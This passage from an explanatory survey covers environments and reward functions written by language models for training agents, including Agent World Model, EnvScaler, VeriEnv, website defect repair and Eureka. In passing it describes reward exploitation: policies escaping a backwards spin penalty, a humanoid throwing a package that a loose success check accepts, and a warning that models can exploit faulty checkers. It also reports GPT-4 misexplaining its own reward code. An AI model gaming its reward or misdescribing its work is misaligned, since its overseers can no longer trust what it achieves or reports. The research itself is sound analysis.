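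| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model produced recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its collections often contained dozens of near-copies of the same image and were hardly more varied than random ones. Even when random choices replaced the model's picks within each session, it kept starting new sessions from the same few images. Earle and colleagues call this "stubborn favoritism".

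Giving the model more memory didn't reliably make its collections more varied. A model given ten earlier steps produced less varied collections than one given only the previous step, and several of its runs filled up with nearly identical images of soda cans. The setting closest to OMNI-EPIC's interest judge gave the model its full session history and required it to explain how each published image differed from the existing collection. This setting scored 0.595 for visual variety and 0.697 for captions, which was no real improvement on the standard setting. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and repeatedly produced images of mushrooms.

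Giving the model a thousand different personas, such as a bored teenager or someone fond of campfire smoke, brought variety close to the human level. But 10 to 20% of the images in those collections were noisy patterns that rarely appeared in other settings, and these probably inflated the scores.

The Picbreeder results are indirect evidence about OMNI-EPIC. The model was prompted to make images that resemble familiar objects, which favours obvious choices, and choosing pictures differs from judging robot tasks. OMNI-EPIC also compares every new task with its closest neighbours before accepting it. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that OMNI-EPIC would keep producing varied tasks over thousands of them, since its runs with training covered only about 25 each.

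### What "any simulatable task" means in practice

Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC can "in principle" create any task that a computer can simulate, since a model that writes Python could write a new simulator. They call this goal Darwin Completeness and acknowledge that the current system does not reach it, because all its tasks run in one physics simulator, PyBullet.

Even if a programming language can express every environment, a model may not find the useful ones or write them correctly. In the experiments, a language model wrote varied tasks for simple robots in one simulator, and the main robot could learn many of them. Each task had its own policy, and the researchers didn't test those policies on other tasks, so the experiments don't show that the tasks make a better general learner. Mitsides and colleagues later trained a single learner on generated levels, but only within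 the rules of Craftax.

The need for a success check also limits which tasks are usable. Code can easily test whether a robot has crossed a bridge, but not whether it has arranged some boxes to look like an elephant. Faldor and colleagues tried models that judge success from images, found them too inaccurate in early tests, and went back to code.

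## Generated websites and software services for training language agents

Most of the learners described so far were small networks that played games or controlled simulated robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same idea to language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as a function that searches for flights or cancels an order. For these agents, an environment is working software and the data it uses, such as an online shop where a task might be to return a faulty pressure cooker.

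Real services are poorly suited to training agents because many block automated visitors, outsiders can't reset them, and an agent's mistakes affect real customers. Environments built by hand avoid these problems, but there are few of them. For example, τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has three. A language model can also simulate a service by generating each reply, but this takes a model call at every step, and the model may lose track of what has already changed. Most systems in this section have a language model write the service once as a program, so that ordinary code keeps track of the data.

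*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that generating thousands of tasks for the same few services isn't enough, because an agent trained under one set of rules often fails when the tools or the feedback change. This is a position paper, so the evidence for its claim has to come from systems that generate many services.

### How Agent World Model builds a service

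Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present Agent World Model, one of the largest such systems, in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-5 writes each service in six stages. One example is a copy of Spotify, where a user wants to add the song "Blinding Lights" to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes".

1. **Scenario.** Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 describes 1,000 websites and apps. A filter removes news sites, encyclopedias and other services whose value lies in their content, because a model can invent believable orders and bookings but not a useful encyclopedia. Other filters remove near-duplicates and limit common types such as shops.
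2. **User tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each scenario. The agent must be able to complete them through tool calls alone, as a user who has already logged in.
3. **Database schema.** This is the list of tables and their columns. The playlist task needs tables for users, artists, tracks and playlists, and one that records which tracks are in which playlist.
4. **Records.** GPT-5 fills the tables with data that makes every task possible. Here, the user must already have a playlist with the right name, and the song must be in the catalogue.
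5. **Tool interface.** GPT-5 first specifies the tools and their inputs, then writes the Python code behind them. In early trials, writing the code directly often produced tools that didn't fit together. The Spotify copy has 45 tools.
6. **Checker.** For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. In the example, it looks for "Blinding Lights" among the tracks that are new to the playlist.

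The tasks come before the software, so GPT-5 creates only the tables and tools that the tasks require. This keeps the software manageable. The system runs the generated database and code, and if something fails, it gives GPT-5 a summary of the error and up to five attempts to fix it.

The result was 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks and 35,062 tools. An average environment has about 2,000 lines of code and costs 57 cents in model use. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 inspect 100 of the environments, it found bugs in 74 and classified 14% of the tasks as blocked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83 and classified 11.5% of the tasks as blocked.

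### Why the checking code needs a judge

Agent World Model uses GPT-5 to judge each attempt from the checking code's output and a record of everything the agent did, rather than the simpler method of using the code's output directly as the reward. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for partial progress, and 0 if the agent made a mistake or was stopped by a fault in the environment. An invalid tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

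Two of the published cases show why neither the database comparison nor the judge is enough alone. In one, the environment malfunctioned when an agent tried to create a routine. The database didn't change, so strict code would have recorded a failure, but the record of the attempt indicated that the request had in effect been met. In the other, a faulty tool call led an agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the copy. Every later call succeeded, so a judge that saw only those calls could easily have accepted the result, but the database comparison showed that the real event hadn't changed.

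GPT-5.1's verdicts as a judge are fairly stable. It judged each of 100 attempts five times, and its verdict on whether the task was complete varied in 9.2% of them. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake five times.

### Results outside the generated environments

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks made by other groups. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly. In τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated airline, shop and telecom customers, and in MCP-Universe it uses real online services. The table gives scores for the model with 8 billion parameters.

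| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Services simulated by GPT-5 | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| EnvScaler (a rival system) | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model, judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 10.62 |
| Agent World Model, code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model, code and judge | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Combining code with the judge came first or tied for first in all nine comparisons, which covered three model sizes and three benchmarks. The judge alone beat code alone in six of the nine, although Wang and colleagues describe the judge alone as the weakest option.

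Most of the improvement over the untrained model on BFCLv3 came from single requests. On the part that requires a series of exchanges, which is closest to what the environments were built to teach, the 8-billion-parameter model improved only from 43.88 to 45.00, and the smallest model got slightly worse. The penalty for invalid calls may explain part of this pattern, since it trains models to format tool calls correctly.

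Training on more environments also helped. The smallest model got much worse after training on 10, improved with 100 and improved further with 526. This fits Zhang, Kong and colleagues' argument but isn't a clean test of it, because each environment comes with about the same number of tasks, so adding environments also added tasks.

Unlike EnvGen, Agent World Model doesn't adjust its tasks to the learner. During training, each model failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging. But if bugs block 11.5% to 14% of tasks, a large share of the unsolved ones may be impossible.

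### EnvScaler: skeletons, scenarios and two testing agents

Agent World Model starts from little more than a list of names. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of generation from scratch as the latest stage in a progression that began with existing tasks and then moved to real-world systems. The earlier starting points are still in use.

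*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing tasks. A language model reads requests from two public datasets, keeps those that imply a service with changing data, and works out what service each would need. It then plans the service's data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python program that forms the environment's skeleton.

EnvScaler tests each skeleton with two agents. The first is given the tools and the current data but not the code, and it makes sensible calls and deliberately bad ones, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. The second reads the tool's code, its reply and the resulting change in the data, and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. After 100 rounds, EnvScaler keeps the environment if at least 85% of the calls passed. This left 191 environments, costing about one dollar each.

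A model then creates about 7,000 scenarios. For each one, it fills the environment with data and then writes a task to suit the data, whereas Agent World Model writes the tasks first and creates data to suit them. The same model also breaks the task into conditions and writes a small function to check each one. The reward, computed without a judge, is the share of conditions that hold at the end, so meeting three out of four earns 0.75.

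The two-agent test examines single tool calls, but most tasks need several. If a task depends on five calls and each has an independent 85% chance of working properly, the chance that all five work is only 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The 85% is the minimum for keeping an environment, so most should do better. Still, compounding failures may help explain why GPT-5.1 judged 57.1% of tasks in a sample of EnvScaler's environments to be blocked, against 14% for Agent World Model. That comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who had an interest in the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the code of Song and colleagues' environments above 8.5 on average on all three measures, but those measures also concern the tools and not whole tasks.

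Training in EnvScaler's environments nonetheless improved models' scores on tests of tool use. Song and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models to imitate a larger model's attempts in 140 environments, then used reinforcement learning in the other 51. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 rose from 28.88 to 37.00 with imitation and to 41.88 with both. On ACEBench-Agent, imitation accounted for almost all of the gain, raising the score from 60.00 to 71.67, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.50.

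These scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. Wang and colleagues measured a score of 43.88 for the same untrained model on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, which is higher than EnvScaler's model scored after all its training in Song and colleagues' tests. The two groups evidently ran the benchmark differently, and gains of about ten points can depend on such differences.

### Recreating real websites

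Agent World Model and EnvScaler give agents tools to call but no web pages to look at. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) presents VeriEnv, which copies existing sites so that agents can practise clicking and typing. A coding agent based on GPT-5.2 receives screenshots of a site and writes a working version, including the database. It then opens the copy in a browser and fixes any faults it finds. Copying one site takes about 83 minutes and costs $3.60.

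Because the system has access to the database, it can write tasks with answers that code can check. One task, in a copy of an apartment-rental site, is to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and give the name and price of the first one. A short program runs the same search directly on the data to confirm that the task is possible and find the right answer.

The copies are sometimes faulty. Chae and colleagues report 149 recreated sites and 7,400 tasks, but in their error analysis they count 39 failures among 136 sites, often because the coding agent hadn't written a script to start the server or because task generation had failed. That leaves 97 sites, the same number used for training. Four graduate students examined a small sample and found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the checkers were correct. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled it with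 different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched. Checkers that give the same result every time are easier to inspect than a judge, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on the models' own successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on five sites that the models hadn't trained on, Qwen3-4B improved from 7.88% to 13.94% and Llama 3.2 3B from 3.03% to 12.73%. On live websites, Llama improved from 11.36% to 24.55%, but training it on an existing collection of web-agent data instead helped almost as much, raising it to 24.09%. Chae and colleagues attribute this to overlap between that collection and the test data.

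### Software-engineering and terminal tasks

Software engineering suits this approach particularly well because many programs already have tests. The environment is a folder of source code with a command line, where the agent edits files, runs commands and reads the output. A language model can create a task by putting a bug into a working program, and the tests that now fail are used to check the agent's repair. Terminal tasks include other jobs, such as configuring a server, and a script inspects the machine afterwards. Li and colleagues treat code as one of eight main domains for agent environments. Tests can be wrong, though. Wang and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, needed revision because it had misjudged some solutions.

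### A shop that cannot complete a sale

The most detailed study of what goes wrong in generated websites is by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. One of their examples is an online shop where the agent has to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages look normal, and the list of products shows a suitable mouse at $24.99. But nobody can complete the task:

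- The page for the mouse gives its price as $34.99, which is over the limit.
- The "Add to cart" button changes what the page displays but adds nothing to the cart in the database.
- There is no working route to the cart.
- The checker waits for the order's status to become "placed", but no button on the site can change that status.

An agent fails here whether it does everything right or clicks at random. A person looking at screenshots would probably approve the site, and a check for broken links would find only one of the four faults.

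Zhang and colleagues generated 500 websites with 6,842 tasks in six areas, including shopping, banking and healthcare. Before any repairs, a site had 12.4 defects on average, and 4.9 of them blocked a task. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that a search through possible actions found a way to complete them. The study sorts defects into four classes.

| Class | What is wrong | Example |
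|---|---|---|
| Structural | A page, link or menu is missing | The link to the checkout leads nowhere |
| Semantic | The content is invalid | A price field reads "TBD" |
| Consistency | Two pages contradict each other | The mouse costs $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another |
| Feasibility | The task lacks a necessary step | No button places the order |

Counting defects is a poor way to judge a generated site because defects vary in severity. Semantic defects were among the most common but often did little harm, since an agent can usually buy a product with a badly written description. Feasibility defects were rarer but the most likely to make a task impossible.

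### The repair loop

The repair method first converts each site into a structured description of its pages, links, data, tasks, and the actions allowed to change the data. It then repeats four steps.

1. Ordinary code looks for unreachable pages, broken links and invalid data.
2. Four copies of GPT-4, each with its own instructions, look for one class of defect each. A finding by one can prompt another to look again. If two pages disagree about a price, for example, the copy responsible for feasibility checks whether the task still works.
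3. The system ranks the defects and repairs the one with the highest priority, changing only the parts of the site involved.
4. It rechecks the repaired part and its surroundings.

The ranking uses the formula

priority = λ₁ · severity + λ₂ · log(1 + dependents) + λ₃ · scope − λ₄ · cost

where "dependents" is the number of other defects that depend on this one, "scope" is the number of pages and tasks it affects, "cost" is an estimate of how hard the repair is, and the λs are fixed weights. A missing cart page would rank high, because the system can't properly test the checkout until the cart exists.

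Three rounds reduced the average number of defects from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. Later rounds brought little further improvement. The table compares the final result with simpler methods applied to the same sites.

| Method | Defects per site | Feasible tasks | Tasks people completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.4 | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules only | 9.8 | 53.2% | 27.2% |
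| One GPT-4 checker | 6.2 | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Five GPT-4 checks with a majority vote | 5.8 | 79.6% | 69.1% |
| Full method | 3.3 | 94.8% | 91.4% |

A cut-down version that used about as much text as the single GPT-4 checker still made 87.4% of tasks feasible, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole difference.

The 94.8% figure is open to doubt because the repair loop uses the same kind of search that produces it. Zhang and colleagues therefore separately wrote a second search program, which found 92.9% of a sample of tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and found 91.7% feasible. Although the researchers did the replaying themselves, the three figures are close enough to make the improvement credible.

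### The effect of repairs on trained agents

The agents in this study were networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained with PPO, and not language models. On the repaired sites they also received rewards for progress:

reward = 1 if the task is complete + 0.5 × the increase in progress − 0.2 if the site rejects a change to its data − 0.01 per step

Progress is the weighted share of a task's conditions that hold in the database or the session. The mouse task has five conditions: the agent has visited the right product, the price is within the limit, the product is in the cart, the checkout form is valid and the order has gone through. If they have equal weight, each condition the agent meets adds 0.1 to the reward, and the purchase adds another 1. On the unrepaired site, the agent would get no credit for pressing "Add to cart", because the cart in the database stays empty.

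Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on three outside benchmarks without further training. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Training sites | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired, reward only for completion | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired, with rewards for progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

Repairs and progress rewards both seem to have helped, although the first increase on WebArena, from 12.4 to 14.7, is within the margin of error. The feasibility check mattered most. Without it, success on generated sites the agents hadn't seen fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

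It isn't clear that broken sites would harm language models as much. Under GRPO, an impossible task may mainly waste computing time, since every attempt gets the same reward. A checker that rewards the wrong outcome is more dangerous, because the model can exploit it.

### What laboratories generate and what they buy

Some leading laboratories train on generated environments. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model describes a process that created thousands of executable environments for general agents. Alibaba's Tongyi group, which works on the Qwen models, described a similar process but used it to produce examples for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. Neither released its environments or the code that generates them, so outsiders can't measure defects in these environments as Zhang and colleagues did in their own.

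Laboratories also buy environments, as Barber and Denain's interviews showed. VeriEnv's cost of $3.60 per site is thousands of times less than the usual price of a bought website copy. But buyers pay largely for reliability, and about a quarter of the VeriEnv checkers in the human review were wrong. Public evidence shows that laboratories both generate and buy environments, but not how much of their training depends on each. The two sources can also overlap, since companies that sell environments can use language models to write them.

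## How Eureka has a language model write reward functions

A generated environment can work perfectly and still teach the wrong behaviour if its reward is badly written. OMNI-EPIC has one model write the environment, the reward and the success check, whereas in Eureka people supply the simulator and a way to measure success, and GPT-4 writes only the reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eureka* that these rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on most of 29 simulated robot tasks. Researchers usually compare later reward-generating systems with Eureka.

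### The reward design problem

Rewards are hard to write because a goal that is easy to check can be hard to learn from. In one Eureka task, a simulated five-fingered robot hand, the Shadow Hand, has to turn a cube to a series of target orientations. Success is measured by how many targets in a row it reaches to within 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. An untrained hand hardly ever reaches one by accident, so a learner rewarded only for success would have almost nothing to learn from. A more useful reward also gives credit for turning the cube closer to the target. Deciding how much credit to give, and whether to reward anything else, usually takes trial and error. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards this way, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal.

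The problem has a formal statement. Let M be the environment, R the code of a reward function, and A_M(R) the policy that comes out of training in M with R as the reward. The success measure F gives any policy a single score. The reward design problem is to find

R* = argmax_R F(A_M(R))

which is the reward code whose trained policy scores highest on F. Nobody can work out F by reading the reward code. The designer has to train a policy on the reward and test it, so every guess costs a training run.

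The reward function R doesn't have to resemble the fitness function F. In a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, F records only whether the drawer is open far enough, but one of Eureka's best reward functions also gives credit for bringing the gripper close to the handle.

### One round of the search

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the robot observes. Variable names in that code, such as `object_rot` and `fingertip_pos`, show which quantities a reward can use. The rest of the prompt is general advice on writing rewards, the same for every task. An earlier system, Language to Rewards, restricted the model to filling in a template and setting the parameters of reward terms that people had already programmed.

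GPT-4 independently writes 16 candidate reward functions. Many may fail to run, but all 16 are unlikely to fail. If only 30% of candidates ran, the chance of 16 failures would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

Eureka then trains a separate policy with PPO on each working candidate, and the policy's score on F becomes the candidate's score. It sends the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a text summary of that policy's training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists the value of each reward component at ten points during training, along with F and the episode length, so every reward function has to return its components separately as well as their total.

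In one published example, a humanoid robot is learning to run. Its reward has a component for speed, which rose from 1.05 to 204 during training, and one for upright posture, which stayed near 3.3. The prompt offers three rules for reading such numbers:

- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component hardly changes, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

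GPT-4 rescaled the speed component so that a value of 204 would become about 3, and added a penalty for effort. The score on F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. However, GPT-4 also rescaled the posture component, which was already too flat, and made it even flatter.

Each later round produces 16 revisions of the previous round's best reward. A search has five rounds, and Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they tried up to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 rewards for each task. One search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors.

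### A published edit, line by line

Ma and colleagues also show how the search changed a reward for the cube-turning hand. In the table, d is the difference between the cube's orientation and its target orientation, m is the distance from the cube to the nearest fingertip, and ω is how fast the cube is turning.

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) |
| Distance | m | exp(−10m), kept between 0 and 1 |
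| Spin penalty | none | exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spin penalty |

**Rotation.** This component is 1 when the cube matches the target and falls as the mismatch grows. Changing 20 to 30 makes it fall faster. When the cube is 30 degrees off, the value drops from 0.71 to 0.60, and at 90 degrees from 0.05 to 0.01. The learner therefore has more to gain from a precise match, but gets less guidance when the cube is far from the target.

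The original line adds the distance between the fingertips and the cube to the reward, so the hand earns more by keeping its fingers away. The new line rewards closeness instead, giving 1 when a fingertip is at the cube's centre and about 0.37 when the nearest one is 10 cm away.

The new spin penalty is supposed to discourage fast spinning, but it falls as speed rises above the threshold of 0.5. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and below 0.01 at 1.5, so a learner can escape it by spinning the cube faster.

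**Total.** The weights make rotation the most important component.

A training log for the same task contains a similar mistake. The first reward had only a rotation component and scored 9.29. GPT-4 then proposed a penalty for large speeds but wrote one that shrinks as speed rises, and the score went up to 10.43. Luck may explain the increase, because Eureka trains each candidate only once during the search and keeps the best of 16. The backwards penalty may also have helped by accident. Either way, the search kept the reward because its policy scored well on F. GPT-4's explanation of the code was wrong, so finding out what a generated reward encourages requires reading the code itself.

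### Results on 29 tasks

The 29 tasks covered ten kinds of robot. Nine of the tasks were standard ones from the simulator Isaac Gym, such as balancing a pole or flying a quadcopter. The other 20 used a pair of Shadow Hands for jobs such as opening scissors or throwing an object from one hand to the other. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the ones active researchers had written for the benchmarks.

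Eureka reports that it outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because in the detailed results it matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

The average improvement was 52%, on a scale that puts different tasks side by side:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

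Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on F. A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the human reward. A few scores were extremely high, so the researchers limited each one to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One reward for the cabinet task scored 11.98, for example, which would count as 3. Even then, a single task at the maximum adds about seven percentage points to the average improvement, so the 52% doesn't describe a typical task.

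Further experiments tested parts of the method:

- When the summary contained only the values of F and not those of the components, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with more joints to control.
- Writing 32 rewards at once gave worse results than two rounds of 16. Revision therefore helped at this budget, although Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for the full search.
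- GPT-3.5 produced worse rewards than GPT-4, but they still matched or beat the human ones on most Isaac Gym tasks.
- Starting the search from a human reward improved on both that reward and ordinary Eureka in every task tested. In a water-pouring task, one round of revision raised the success rate from 11% to 91%.

On the Isaac Gym tasks, most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written ones. A few of the better ones correlated negatively, so they tended to give high values where the human-written reward gave low ones.

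Eureka's best-known demonstration is pen spinning, in which a simulated Shadow Hand twirls a pen through a fixed series of positions. Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and trained a policy on it. They then continued training with the same reward on the positions that make up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. A policy given only the first stage of training couldn't complete one spin, and neither could one trained on the spin from scratch. Success therefore depended on the two-stage training, which people had designed, as well as on the reward.

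### How far the claim of human-level design holds

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as human-level reward design. Their comparison favours Eureka in one important way, because it compares the best of as many as 400 Eureka rewards with a single fixed human-written reward. The researchers who wrote the human rewards had presumably tried several versions, but probably not hundreds, and they may not have been trying to maximise exactly the same F. For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues do run training five more times with each winning reward, which removes much of the luck in individual runs.

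Some of the human-written rewards were also poor. Policies trained with the one for pouring water succeeded 11% of the time, so beating it is little evidence that Eureka could beat a reward that a skilled designer had spent a few more days on.

The training settings, however, favoured the human rewards. Ma and colleagues used settings that the benchmarks' designers had tuned for their own rewards, and did not retune them for Eureka's. Eureka's lead might have been larger if the settings had been tuned for each reward.

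Later researchers ran Eureka with other models and smaller budgets, and got mixed results. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on six Isaac Gym tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max and 80 candidates per task. The average normalised score was 1.46, above the human level of 1. But on the cube-turning task Eureka's reward scored 4.93, below the human reward's 6.94, and on another task it was very slightly behind.

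Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, ran Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, with a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1 nano) and 40 candidates per run. The average run did worse than the human reward on all five tasks. The best of the ten runs did better than the human reward on four, in some cases by less than the margin of error. These results suggest that Eureka's success depends on running many searches and keeping the best result, so a user who runs only one search should expect a worse result. They don't refute the original results, because GPT-4.1 nano was much weaker than the best models available in 2025.

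### Who defines success

Eureka needs the fitness function F to pick the best of each batch of 16 rewards, to compile the summary that GPT-4 receives, and to choose the final reward. People wrote F for all 29 tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls therefore object that Eureka automates the refinement of rewards but can't define good performance for itself.

How serious this is depends on the task. F is often a single line of code, such as a test of whether an object is within 3 cm of its target, and is far easier to write than a good reward. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) cites Eureka as evidence that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete. That may be nearly true for tasks with an obvious test of success, but it is much less plausible when people care about how a robot does something, since a one-line test can't easily capture that.

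Ma and colleagues tried one way around the problem with the running humanoid, for which F measures only forward progress. In a separate experiment, a person watched the robot after each round and described in everyday language what should change, and this text replaced the automatic summary. The researchers then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a little more slowly but had a gait that looked safer and more stable.

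Text2Reward, another early system, also relies on people's comments. A language model writes reward code from a description of the goal and the environment, and people can ask for changes after seeing the result. According to Su and colleagues, the system reached success rates above 94% on new locomotion tasks. This feedback avoids the need for a formula, but somebody has to watch the robot in every round.

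Cardenoso and Caarls instead have the language model write the success measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and its goal. Three times, the model proposes a way to measure performance and writes code for it, which produces three separate evaluators. After each round of training, each evaluator selects the reward it rates highest, and the majority decides. The table compares LEARN-Opt with Eureka, which had access to the human measures. Cardenoso and Caarls used each final reward to train policies from four new random starting points, then scored the policies on the human measures.

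| Task and measure | Human reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged "ant" (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
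| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

LEARN-Opt's best rewards were about as good as Eureka's, so a language model can write a workable success measure for simple tasks. But human-written success measures determined which of the ten runs counted as the best. A user without one would have no equally reliable way to choose a run, and the average run was worse than the human reward on every task. Giving LEARN-Opt the human-written measures during the search made its results more consistent on several tasks, and raised the average on the ant task from 5.30 to 7.01.

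Video is another way to judge a policy. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested Eureka with GPT-5 on a task where a humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package to the target. F checked only where the package ended up, so the policy counted as a success, and the numerical summary did not show what was wrong.

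Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks, such as standing behind the package and keeping in contact with it. A vision-language model scores videos of each trained policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask and explains each score. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score and uses the explanations to guide the next revision. On four whole-body tasks, the resulting policies followed the instructions more closely than Eureka's and succeeded about as often. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, both systems' policies followed the instructions well.

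Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the policies followed the instructions, which weakens the evidence for better behaviour. A search that selects for high ratings from one model may also get high ratings from a similar model partly because both miss the same errors. Human ratings like those in Ma and colleagues' study would be a better test.

### DrEureka and the move to real robots

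A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot, because the simulated friction, weight and motor strength never exactly match the real ones. Engineers often use domain randomisation, which varies these properties during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. Choosing the range is another design problem. If it is too narrow, the policy may fail on the real robot, and if it is too wide, the task may be too hard to learn.

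DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up from Eureka's developers, has a language model write the reward and choose how to randomise the simulation, as *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) describes. The prompt also asks for safe behaviour, which Lee and colleagues say makes the rewards harder to exploit. Safe behaviour matters more on a physical robot, which violent movements can break. DrEureka's search still runs in simulation, since testing hundreds of candidate rewards on a physical robot would be slow and risky.

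### EvoNav: cheap tests before full training

Eureka trains a policy for every candidate reward function that runs, including those that turn out to be useless. This is practical in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once, but not in slower simulators. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to find a reward function for a robot that has to cross a space full of moving people. It tests candidates in three stages, starting with the stage that needs the least computation.

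The first stage involves no training. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 scenarios with ten recorded routes in each. Simple rules rank the routes, with those that reach the goal at the top and those that end in a collision at the bottom. Each candidate reward function ranks the same routes by how much reward they would earn, and its score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With three routes, a reward function that puts the best one first but swaps the other two gets 0.5. The language model revises eight candidates over ten generations, and each generation takes only minutes on an ordinary processor.

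The revised candidates then train small policies for 8,000 steps at a time, over 16 rounds of further revision. They train full policies only in the last three rounds, for 10 million steps each.

The table shows results for the version of the task in which people vary in size and speed and sometimes change their destination. All the policies used the same network and training method, so they differ only in the reward.

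| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% |
| CARD, another language-model method | 91.35% | 6.12% |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% |

EvoNav used 9.2 hours of GPU time and CARD used 36. Zhao and colleagues don't give a figure for Eureka. Most of the improvement came before any full training, since rewards taken from the end of the small-policy stage already reached 92.93%. The last stage mainly replaced collisions with timeouts.

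The exact size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models in the same paper, the robot trained with EvoNav, using the same model, reached the goal 91.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the robot trained with the human-designed reward. EvoNav's robot also spent nearly twice as much of its time in places where people were about to walk. The rules for ranking routes don't account for this, because they cover only success, progress and collisions. Lightweight tests save computing time, but they also require people to get another success measure right.

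### R²E: keeping good rewards and finding different ones

Eureka stores the best reward function it has found, but each new round revises the best one from the round before. If round three's best is worse than round two's, round four still builds on round three's. The 16 candidates in a round can also include duplicates. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) describes a running task in which two of Eureka's candidates were the same reward with different variable names (`forward_velocity_reward` and `velocity_reward`), and Eureka did a full training run for each.

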